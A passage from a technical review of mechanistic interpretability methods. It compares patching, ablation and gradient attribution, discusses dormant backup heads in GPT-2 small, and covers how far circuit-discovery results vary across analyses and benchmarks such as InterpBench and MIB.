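Neither quantity bounds the other. If we add a fourth carrier that contributes −2 on both inputs and raise c to 2.5, the readouts remain 3.5 and −1. Patching the fourth carrier changes nothing, since its contrast is zero, but ablating it on B raises the readout from −1 to +1 and flips the decision. The readout is a plain sum, so this difference does not come from the interaction terms that explained the gap between noising and denoising.

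The kind of ablation matters, however. Khemais sets a carrier's contribution to zero. Mean ablation over A and B would replace −0.5 with 0.25, and the resulting readout of −0.25 would also fail to flip the decision. Resample ablation would draw its value from A half the time, which would make it identical to the patch in those cases. The result therefore distinguishes patching from removing the carrier's contribution, but a researcher who ablates by resampling is partly measuring the contrast between A and B again.

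### How far the additive model applies

Khemais makes four assumptions: the carriers add to the stream along fixed directions, they span only a few dimensions (the proofs don't use this assumption), deleting some carriers leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, and the decision depends on a linear function of the stream. The assumption about deletion rules out self-repair, so the example shows that redundancy alone can produce the disagreement. It doesn't show how much of the disagreement in a real model comes from redundancy.

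He tested the theory on small four-layer transformers. Each reads three key–value pairs, then a marker and a key, and must return the matching value. The marker indicates whether the displayed key is the true one or the network must first undo a fixed substitution. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP flipped the answer in 85 per cent of 20 test pairs. Ablating the same site by editing its weights left the network correct on 57 per cent of the inputs that had received the patch. He also proves that projecting a direction out of one component's output matrix gives exactly the same result as projecting it out of that component's activation and rerunning the later layers, so the difference does not come from editing weights instead of activations.

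The additive model did less well when Khemais ablated several components at once. An attention head's output feeds the MLP in the same layer, so removing the head also changes what the MLP adds. Khemais measured the resulting discrepancy in logits for 14 sets of ablated components and found an apparent threshold. The additive model predicted the edited network well for every set with a discrepancy below 6.78 and poorly for every set above 9.95. No set fell in between. He then applied this rule unchanged to all 39 possible sets, 25 of them new. Nine broke the rule, and seven fell in the previously empty gap. He withdrew the threshold and kept a weaker claim, that larger discrepancies go with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83).

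Ablating more components could reverse the error. In one of these networks, removing a single head made the model undo the substitution when it should not have, while removing both that head and its layer's MLP made the model fail to undo it when it should have. Under the additive theory, this reversal can happen only if at least one of the two ablations fails the theory's conditions for a clean collapse onto one reading. His networks also lack GPT-2's final normalisation step, so the linear readout is exact for them but only approximate for most language models.

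### What ablation and gradients miss together

In the three-carrier example every carrier is active. A harder case is a dormant backup, which has no effect at all until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can reliably detect it. In their construction, q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, a is the activation of the backup, and the contribution to the right answer is

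q + (1 − q) a

With q = 1 and a = 1, the contribution is 1. Ablating the backup sets a to 0 but leaves the contribution at 1. The slope with respect to a is 1 − q, which is 0, so attribution patching also gives the backup a score of zero. A head with no connection to the output would get the same scores. But removing the primary component sets q to 0. The backup then supplies the whole contribution, and ablating it lowers the contribution from 1 to 0.

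Exact patching also misses the backup here, because any value inserted for a is multiplied by zero. It can detect the backup only if the prompt that receives the patch already turns the primary component off.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares the two states directly:

1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how far the output moves.
2. Ablate the primary heads and record the new output.
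3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure how much further the output moves.
4. Subtract the size of the first movement from the size of the second.

A head that matters equally in both states scores zero, and a backup scores high. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so it can be computed without the correct answer.

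Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Score | Intact model only | Name Movers removed only | Growth between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
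| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP∗, gradient blocking only | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The results differ much more between columns than between rows. In the intact model, exact ablation finds the backups no better than the gradient estimates do, so the gradient approximation is not the main problem. The same gradients find the backups almost as well as exact ablation does once they are used to compare the two states. The methods' shared error on backups therefore comes from the state in which they test the model.

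The gain doesn't come from damaging the model in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at a similar depth to the Name Movers whose removal disturbed the output about as much. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Holding normalisation fixed preserved 81 per cent of the backups' growth and raised the AUC to 0.983, which suggests that the rescaling Rushing and Nanda describe is a minor part of what these backups do.

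Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. The list of documented backups may be incomplete, but the method is still not a reliable detector.

### Checking the backups without ablation

Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the Name Movers, so a method that also ablates the Name Movers might just repeat their procedure. Gong and colleagues built a second list of backups without ablating any heads. They looked for heads that attend from the last token to the right name and whose value and output matrices copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three Name Movers. Gong and colleagues discarded heads close in strength to the weakest Name Mover and called the remaining five dormant. Three of the five are documented backups, and the others are heads 11.1 and 11.6.

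Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on this list, and single ablation reached 0.444. The heads on the list were chosen for their weak contributions, which partly explains the low score. Their behaviour without the Name Movers played no part in the selection, so the high score is good evidence that the backups are not an artefact of the original experiment. However, compiling the list requires knowing what a Name Mover looks like, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know.

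Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the Name Movers also distinguished the documented backups from other heads, with an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which covers only scores that consider each head separately, because this score considers pairs. But heads that are active together need not do the same job. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers along with the top eight heads from either this ranking or conditional co-ablation. Using the heads from conditional co-ablation came closer to the effect of removing the documented backups.

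Evidence from outside IOI is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. On average, the total damage, including that from removing the first four heads, was 6.7 times as great with heads chosen by conditional co-ablation as with random heads. It was 6.9 times as great with heads chosen by AtP∗, which used only the intact model. The blind spot may therefore be less serious for induction than for IOI.

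### Is compensation a response to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a compensating component always depends on the primary one in the same way, and that ablation only makes this dependence visible. On this account, nothing switches on when the primary component fails, contrary to what the word "backup" suggests.

They treat every intervention on a primary component as a point on one scale. For two matched prompts, let m be the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ the partner prompt's value minus the current prompt's. Setting the activation to v is then a dose of

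λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with its value on the partner prompt. The head described earlier outputs 4 if the repeated name came first and 6 if it came second. Mean ablation inserts 5, a dose of 0. Resample ablation gives a dose of +1 or −1, depending on which value is drawn. Zero ablation gives a dose of −5 on a prompt where the head outputs 6, far beyond a full swap. On a prompt where the head outputs 4, the dose is +5, which exaggerates the head's normal signal instead of removing it.

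Ahmad and colleagues then measured how the contribution of a later component changes with the dose. They define the contribution as the amount by which the model's preference for the right answer falls when the later component takes its value from the partner prompt. Between −1 and +1 they fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where own is the component's contribution at a dose of 0 and γ is a fixed slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

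In their main task, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true or false. One or two MLP neurons in each model account for a little over half of the effect. In Gemma-2-9B, one counterweight has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73 on true statements, so it lowers the preference for the right answer by 1.06 in the intact model. At a dose of 0 it lowers that preference by only 0.33, and after a full swap it raises it by 0.40. If we compared only the intact and ablated models, the component would appear to compensate for the ablation. On the dose account, it was already lowering the preference for the right answer in the intact model, and it does so less when the signal it depends on weakens.

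Of the 81 later components that the primary neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. The size of the slope correlated with how well the component's input weights aligned with the primary neurons' output weights (0.55 to 0.82 across the models), but the weights did not predict its sign.

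The lines predicted the responses at doses of ±0.5, which the fits had not used, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This test cannot establish that the relation is exactly linear. A quadratic curve, and even straight segments between neighbouring measurements, predicted the same points better. The lines fail at doses below −1, where the response levels off. Zero ablation often produces doses in that range.

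### Comparing the two explanations

Both explanations imply that ablating one component at a time gives misleading results when components depend on one another. Because the weights are fixed, a later head can respond to an ablation only by computing its usual function on a different input. Its response therefore depends on the shape of that function and its starting point.

The shape of the results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* supports the dose account. Gong and colleagues reduced the Name Movers' output in stages of 25 per cent and measured the damage from ablating a backup at each stage. The average damage rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These steps are nearly equal and show no sign of a threshold, although averaging over eight heads could hide thresholds at different points.

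However, a dormant backup can also produce a straight line. In the construction with q and a, the backup contributes 1 − q, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the primary component weakens. Its contribution of 0 in the intact model distinguishes it from a component that was already opposing the answer.

IOI seems to contain both kinds. Ahmad and colleagues varied Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 and examined the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative Name Mover 10.7, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model, has the steepest slope at −0.89. The next steepest is −0.13. By contrast, the heads usually called backups together add 0.57 to the right answer before anything is removed. Their slopes can be negative because their support grows as the Name Movers weaken. They fit the definition of counterweights, but the term is misleading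 if it suggests that they normally oppose the answer.

The dose account also covers only part of the documented backups. Two of the eight are in layer 9, alongside the varied Name Movers, and heads in one layer cannot affect each other. Four follow the law. The last two, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response, although both did under a different reference convention. (Apart from 10.7, the other two heads that follow the law are the third Name Mover, 10.0, and head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup but Gong and colleagues do not count among the documented eight.)

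The two studies overlap most directly on head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues use as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when all three Name Movers are set to zero. The results do not contradict each other, because the experiments change different heads by different amounts and measure different things. Running both measurements on 10.6 over the same range of doses would show whether it responds only to large or unnatural changes. The evidence so far is against a sudden switch, but it does not show that all compensation was already present as opposition before the heads were changed.

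### What agreement and disagreement indicate

Zero ablation, attribution patching and EAP-IG may all score a head near zero in the intact model because it is a dormant backup. In that case, the second and third scores add almost no evidence that the head is irrelevant. On the IOI backups, a version of EAP-IG adapted to whole heads had an AUC of 0.581, the lowest of the scores tested on the intact model.

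Patching and ablation are more useful together, because redundancy pushes them in opposite directions. The possible combinations suggest different follow-up tests:

| Patching one component | Ablating it | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| large effect | small effect | other components carry the same signal | ablate several together |
| small effect | large effect | its output is the same on both inputs, or the inserted value disrupts the model | change the prompt pair and the inserted value |
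| small effect | small effect | it is irrelevant, dormant or cancelled by another component | repeat after ablating the suspected primary components |

A researcher would notice a problem only in the first two rows. In the third, the methods agree, and finding a backup requires knowing which components to remove first. One conditional co-ablation scan of GPT-2 small takes only 283 forward passes per prompt, plus the intact run. But the model has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so researchers have to choose which set to remove, usually from the same single-component scores. An incomplete set can be enough. Removing one of the three Name Movers gave an AUC of 0.94, whereas adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74.

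## Do different analyses find the same circuit?

Before searching for a circuit, researchers choose a metric, a replacement value, a set of prompts and a size limit. Two competent researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model can choose differently, and their circuits often differ as well. How much the circuits seem to differ depends on the measure of agreement.

### Three measures of agreement

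The Jaccard overlap of circuits A and B is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Two random circuits of k edges each, in a model with N edges, overlap by about k / (2N − k). In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, this chance level is 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.18 for circuits of 10,000. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore far above chance for small circuits but barely above it for large ones.

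A difference in size between two circuits limits how high their overlap can be. A ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.01 with it. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one, doesn't have this limit.

Spearman's rank correlation averages 0 for unrelated rankings. With 144 heads, about 95 per cent of random pairs of rankings have a correlation between −0.17 and 0.17. The measure gives every component equal weight, so two methods can agree on the most important heads and still correlate weakly because they order the unimportant ones differently. Pooling data from several models can also create a correlation. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled five models, circuit size correlated at 0.96 with the share of edges common to all conditions, but the correlation within single models averaged 0.01.

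Cohen's kappa compares what two circuits do instead of which parts they contain:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which both circuits are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of prompts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Observed agreement of 82 per cent therefore gives a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

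### One task analysed in 15,840 ways

In the August preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would report the same circuit. He asked because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is weak evidence if another analyst would have reported a contradictory one.

He registered his plan before the main run and took every option from a published implementation. He tested GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Combining the options gave 18,480 specifications, but one discovery objective crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule that sets circuit size. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse,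 moderate or distributed).

Two specifications drawn at random gave different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. With nine possible claims, this "flip rate" cannot exceed about 89 per cent. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in early layers (41.1 per cent), followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5 per cent). The table shows the flip rate when the two specifications share one analysis choice.

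| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 that ran | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its edges, but differences in size account for much of this. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. About 47 per cent of all pairs differ in size by a factor of at least 25, based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size. Such pairs cannot overlap by more than 4 per cent even if one circuit contains the other. The median is therefore weak evidence of whether analysts who settled on similar sizes would choose the same edges.

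Mahale also dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore found something about the model, but analysts would still often disagree about which layers matter.

The largest and smallest circuits both complicate this figure. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more include so many components that they all produced the same claim. They make up about 40 per cent of the same-size pairs, and excluding them raises a closely related flip rate, which still counts size as part of the claim, from 27.5 to about 45 per cent. But ten-edge circuits account for most of the remaining pairs, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the measured disagreement is therefore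 between circuits that cannot do the task on their own. An analyst who checked their accuracy would probably have rejected them.

The advantage over random circuits also holds only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits lead to more stable claims because a random sample that large touches nearly every component and almost always yields the same description, so stability alone doesn't show that a claim is informative.

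The study covers one model and one task. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when he published. Every discovery objective belongs to the EAP family, so the grid shows how much results vary among these gradient-based methods but does not compare them with exact patching or with analysis of the weights.

### Scoring the same circuit differently

The metric's large influence is consistent with *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, in which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation procedure could change a circuit's faithfulness score considerably. According to Mahale, they concluded that such scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. Mahale used their software library for his grid.

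Papers often leave implicit whether they test a circuit at the edge level or the source level. In an edge-level test, only the selected edges carry signals from the original prompt. In a source-level test, a component with one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on sets of edges that their searches had selected under every condition. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 in the edge-level test, and between 0.51 and 0.99 in the source-level test. For Pythia-1.4B the difference was 0.85, so a circuit that failed almost every prompt in the edge-level test looked nearly complete in the source-level test.

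### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for different circuits that do the same task. It mostly studied sheaves, which are circuits that must work when every other edge carries zero. The search trains an on–off switch for each edge and rewards task performance, a small number of edges, and poor performance by the edges left out. Once it has found one sheaf, the search also penalises reusing any of that sheaf's edges.

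In GPT-2 small, two IOI sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the right name on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On eight other benchmark tasks or subtasks, the overlaps were between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe such overlaps as close to chance, but the IOI sheaves shared about twice as many edges as random sets of the same sizes would (about 46), despite the penalty for sharing.

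Repeated searches also found a small core of edges every time. Across 20 IOI runs without the penalty, 20 edges appeared in every sheaf, and across 20 runs with the penalty, 11 did. Random sets of similar size would have no edge common to all 20 sets. Chen and colleagues then intersected more and more of the sheaves, and the remaining edges kept over 90 per cent accuracy even when only 11 were left.

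Within this core they found three edges that reach 86.7 per cent accuracy on their own. These run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the logits of the names they attend to. A likely explanation is that without query or key input, the head attends equally to every position and so lowers the logit of the repeated name twice. This would favour the right name without the steps that Wang and colleagues describe. If so, the sheaf shows what these parts can do in isolation rather than how the intact model does the task.

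Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Testing one edge at a time would have made all three look dispensable. If the edges only formed a chain, removing one would already block the signal, so they must also affect the intact model by another route.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential. A search that had to avoid the three edges could not find accurate sheaves for IOI as a whole, but it found them when they split the prompts by the order of the opening names. Splitting the prompts makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a sheaf can pick the first name without detecting the repetition.

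Some of the apparent multiplicity of circuits also comes from lenient tests. With Edge Pruning, another trained search, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, but 0.064 when they only had to favour the right answer.

Chen and colleagues found instability in two standard methods as well. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation barely changes the output distribution. When they changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads in each layer, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, and about half that number, 174, appeared in every circuit. EAP returned different edges when they changed only the names in the prompts.

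They also prove that multiple circuits should be common if each edge adds its own contribution to the answer. With 40 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1, there are over a trillion subsets, and each total lies between 0 and 40, so many subsets must have almost equal totals. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences do not change the decision. The proof requires local linearity, which large patches often violate, so it explains why many circuits could exist but does not show how many a real model has.

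### How a comparison rule can create agreement

High overlap can also be misleading. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the language Lean. They generated the proofs from fixed rules and randomised the names and irrelevant premises, so the structure of the task was known. Four of the nine tasks needed one rule, and the other five needed a combination of rules.

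Researchers compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. Overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to a random baseline. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random.

Suppose each model has four high-scoring heads, none of them shared with the other model, and all the other heads are tied. If the software fills the remaining six of ten places in order of head number, it will normally pick the same six heads in both models. The overlap is then 6/14, or 0.43, and comes entirely from tied heads.

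The two models have different weights and may work differently, so low overlap here does not mean that the analyses disagree about one model. The comparison is still useful because changing the tie-breaking rule changed the conclusion about the same two models.

Other conclusions were less fragile. Sheng and Fu looked at components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the corresponding single rules. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on combined proofs most in the settings where these components made up the largest share of the circuit. In the sparse model, ablating them reduced accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs. This test does not require the circuits to match edge by edge.

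### Stability under changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to guarantee stability when the prompts change. Their method can be used with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt at random with probability p, and find a circuit from those that remain.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often each component is selected.
3. Include a component if its share of the runs exceeds a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of runs without it exceeds τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

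The guarantee covers any combination of up to r added, removed or replaced prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4. The chance that a random subset contains none of four replaced prompts is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so replacing them can change a component's share by at most about 0.34. A share above 0.9 therefore stays above 0.5. By this reasoning alone, an included component might become undecided but could not become excluded.

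Anani and colleagues tested the method with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, using IOI, Greater-Than and a harder version of IOI. The certified circuits were at least as accurate as the ordinary ones, with up to 80 per cent fewer edges.

The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, so the choice of metric or ablation method can still change the result. In Mahale's grid, giving both analysts the same random sample of prompts lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for giving them the same metric. The certificate also allows prompts to be replaced with a new kind, which may matter more. Certification also preserves systematic errors. If EAP-IG gives a dormant backup head a score near zero on every subset of prompts, the method will certify that the head is excluded.

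### Can different circuits carry out one computation?

Differences between circuits may not matter if the circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again. The model must produce the target next. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture, and ran ACDC three times per condition for each model on new prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

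In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, and circuits from different bands had 0.366. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when the band stayed the same. Further tests suggested that this variation made little difference to the task:

- When they added edges selected for only one condition to the edges common to all five, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the edges' own condition.
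- In the four larger models, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the full circuit gained over the common edges alone.
- Circuits worked almost equally well on prompts from another run in the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

Transfer was less even in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, but those found on common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

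To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms when they are clearly divided, although mechanisms in a pretrained language model may be more mixed.

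Mahale argues that his IOI circuits are not interchangeable in this way. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. As circuits grew, agreement rose from 52 to 92 per cent, but kappa never exceeded 0.047. The circuits reached similar accuracy by getting different prompts right, so they do not all behave identically.

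This does not establish that the circuits use different mechanisms. Circuits that are right half the time perform at chance, so the kappa between two of them is near zero whatever their components do. Large circuits perform the task but make few errors. If two circuits each miss 11 of 225 prompts, they will share about half an error on average by chance, so kappa depends on a few difficult prompts.

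Bayat Makou and colleagues' own circuits also have low kappas. In the four larger models, pairs agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of prompts, yet kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. This is odd, because circuits from the same band should if anything be more alike. But a kappa near zero doesn't prove that mechanisms differ. If it did, repeated runs of one method on one kind of prompt would have found a new mechanism each time. A better test would include only circuits that perform the task well, and compare their kappas with those from repeated runs of one specification.

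The two papers also use different standards for "the same function". Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly ask whether a circuit keeps its accuracy on new kinds of input, and Mahale asks whether two circuits make the same errors. Two circuits can both keep their accuracy but make different errors if they share a core mechanism and differ in weak edges that determine the answers to the hardest prompts.

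### What disagreement implies about errors

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG using the same prompts and the same number of edges for both. Their comparison shows why overlap is a poor guide to how independent two methods are. The chance column uses the formula above.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap of the two circuits | Chance overlap | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
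| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

In Pythia-1.4B, the two circuits overlapped about 20 times as much as expected by chance, yet one did the task and the other almost never did. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave them disconnected. A circuit can then fail because it lacks a few edges, even if it otherwise resembles a working one.

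Analyses that share assumptions can still disagree. All the specifications in Mahale's grid used gradients to score edges separately on forward passes over IOI prompts, yet they placed the circuit in contradictory parts of the model. The frequent disagreement between activation-space methods therefore does not refute the thesis that they share assumptions.

Disagreement doesn't show that errors are independent either. Suppose ten edges belong to a dormant backup that both analysts' methods miss, and another 1,000 edges are interchangeable. If each analyst selects 100 of the interchangeable edges at random, they will share about ten. Their Jaccard overlap will be about 5 per cent, so the analyses will seem almost unrelated. Yet both make the same error of leaving out all ten backup edges. Jaccard overlap doesn't reflect this shared error because it excludes edges that neither circuit contains.

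The same two analysts could also make independent errors elsewhere, such as including different irrelevant edges. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires knowing which edges the model really uses, and nobody knows that for IOI in GPT-2 small.

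## Do the methods err together when the right answer is known?

Researchers build some networks to contain a circuit they chose in advance, so they know the true circuit, which they don't for GPT-2 small. They can then list every component that a method wrongly includes or leaves out, and compare the errors of two methods.

Suppose a network has 24 heads, 8 of them in the true circuit. Method A misses 3 of the 8 and method B misses 4. If the misses are independent, the methods will share 3 × 4 / 8 = 1.5 of them on average. Three shared misses would suggest a common cause, but this would happen by chance 7 per cent of the time, so one small network is weak evidence. Over sixteen such networks, the expected total of shared misses is 24, with a standard deviation of about 3, and a total of 33 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. Errors on the 16 heads outside the circuit must be counted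 separately, because independence has to hold separately for heads inside and outside the circuit.

### Building the answer into the network

The simplest test beds are transformers that Tracr compiles from programs. These networks are unrealistic because their components rarely interact and most of their weights and activations are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, offer 86 small transformers that learned their circuits by gradient descent. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and for the last it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training has four parts:

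1. Assign each head and MLP in the compiled network to one in the same layer of the new network, which has some spare heads.
2. Patch an assigned component from one input into another, make the matching patch in the compiled network, and penalise the new network if the outputs differ.
3. Patch a spare component and penalise any departure from the correct output.
4. Penalise wrong answers on ordinary runs.

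An earlier version of this training lacked the third part, so it didn't test components outside the intended circuit, and those components could affect the output.

The known answer in these networks therefore comes from activation patching, which favors patching methods over zero ablation. A spare head that always adds the same value passes the third test, because swapping its output for the same value changes nothing. Zero ablation removes that value, which may make the head look like part of the circuit.

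### How the methods score

Gupta and colleagues found that on InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat a method that trains a mask over whole components. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over edges, on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in ordinary trained models. Every circuit had to be the same size as a reference circuit, either the built-in one or one from earlier research. The table shows the percentage of new prompts on which the circuits gave the same answer as the intact model.

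| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench network 97 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| InterpBench network 113 | 99.9 | 59.1 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Eight other InterpBench networks | 97.3–99.9 | 95.7–99.7 | 99.7–100.0 | 96.6–99.4 | 93.9–99.9 |
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Completing acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
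| Completing Python docstrings | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |

EAP and EAP-IG both use gradients to score edges, but EAP fails badly on networks 97 and 113 while EAP-IG doesn't, so methods from one family can fail on different tasks. On docstrings, all four methods and the reference circuit do badly, but the cause may be the limit of 24 edges rather than an assumption the methods share. The table also doesn't show which components each method got wrong.

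*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to publishing an error table. Their method records activations on ordinary runs, without interventions, and uses a sparse linear regression to predict each component from earlier ones. For 16 InterpBench cases, they counted the edges that differ between the true circuit and the one found by EAP, EAP-IG or the regression. They report that the regression matched the other methods' accuracy with much less computation. But these totals don't show whether the methods erred on the same edges. If two methods each get ten edges wrong, they may have erred on the same ten or on twenty different ones.

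The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers more methods. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding causal variables, with four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and trained masks did best on the circuit track. DAS did best on the variable track, where the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, the circuit track scores faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, and the variable track scores whether an intervention changes behaviour as expected. These scores rank the methods but don't show where each one errs.

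In the competition's circuit track, combining several sets of scores worked particularly well. Combining them would not help if every set contained the same errors, so some of the errors must differ. The gain could still come from averaging out random noise, which would leave any shared bias in place. Nonlinear methods made large gains in the variable track, but these are hard to interpret because nonlinear maps can also score well on random models.

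### Do three scores fail on the same circuits?

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses "recovery gap" for its main finding, that a faithfulness score can misrank two circuits of equal size by rating the worse one as more faithful. The study defined the better circuit as the one that matched the intact model's answers more often on new prompts when activations outside the circuit were replaced with resampled ones. For Greater-Than, any valid year counted as a match.

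For some pairs, the researchers edited reference circuits by swapping anywhere from one component to three-quarters of them for others. KL divergence with resampled activations misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of these pairs on the four tasks in ordinary models. It misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits that the discovery methods had returned for the same tasks, depending on the method. Replacing activations with zeros was often much worse, misranking 53.4 per cent of the edited Greater-Than pairs.

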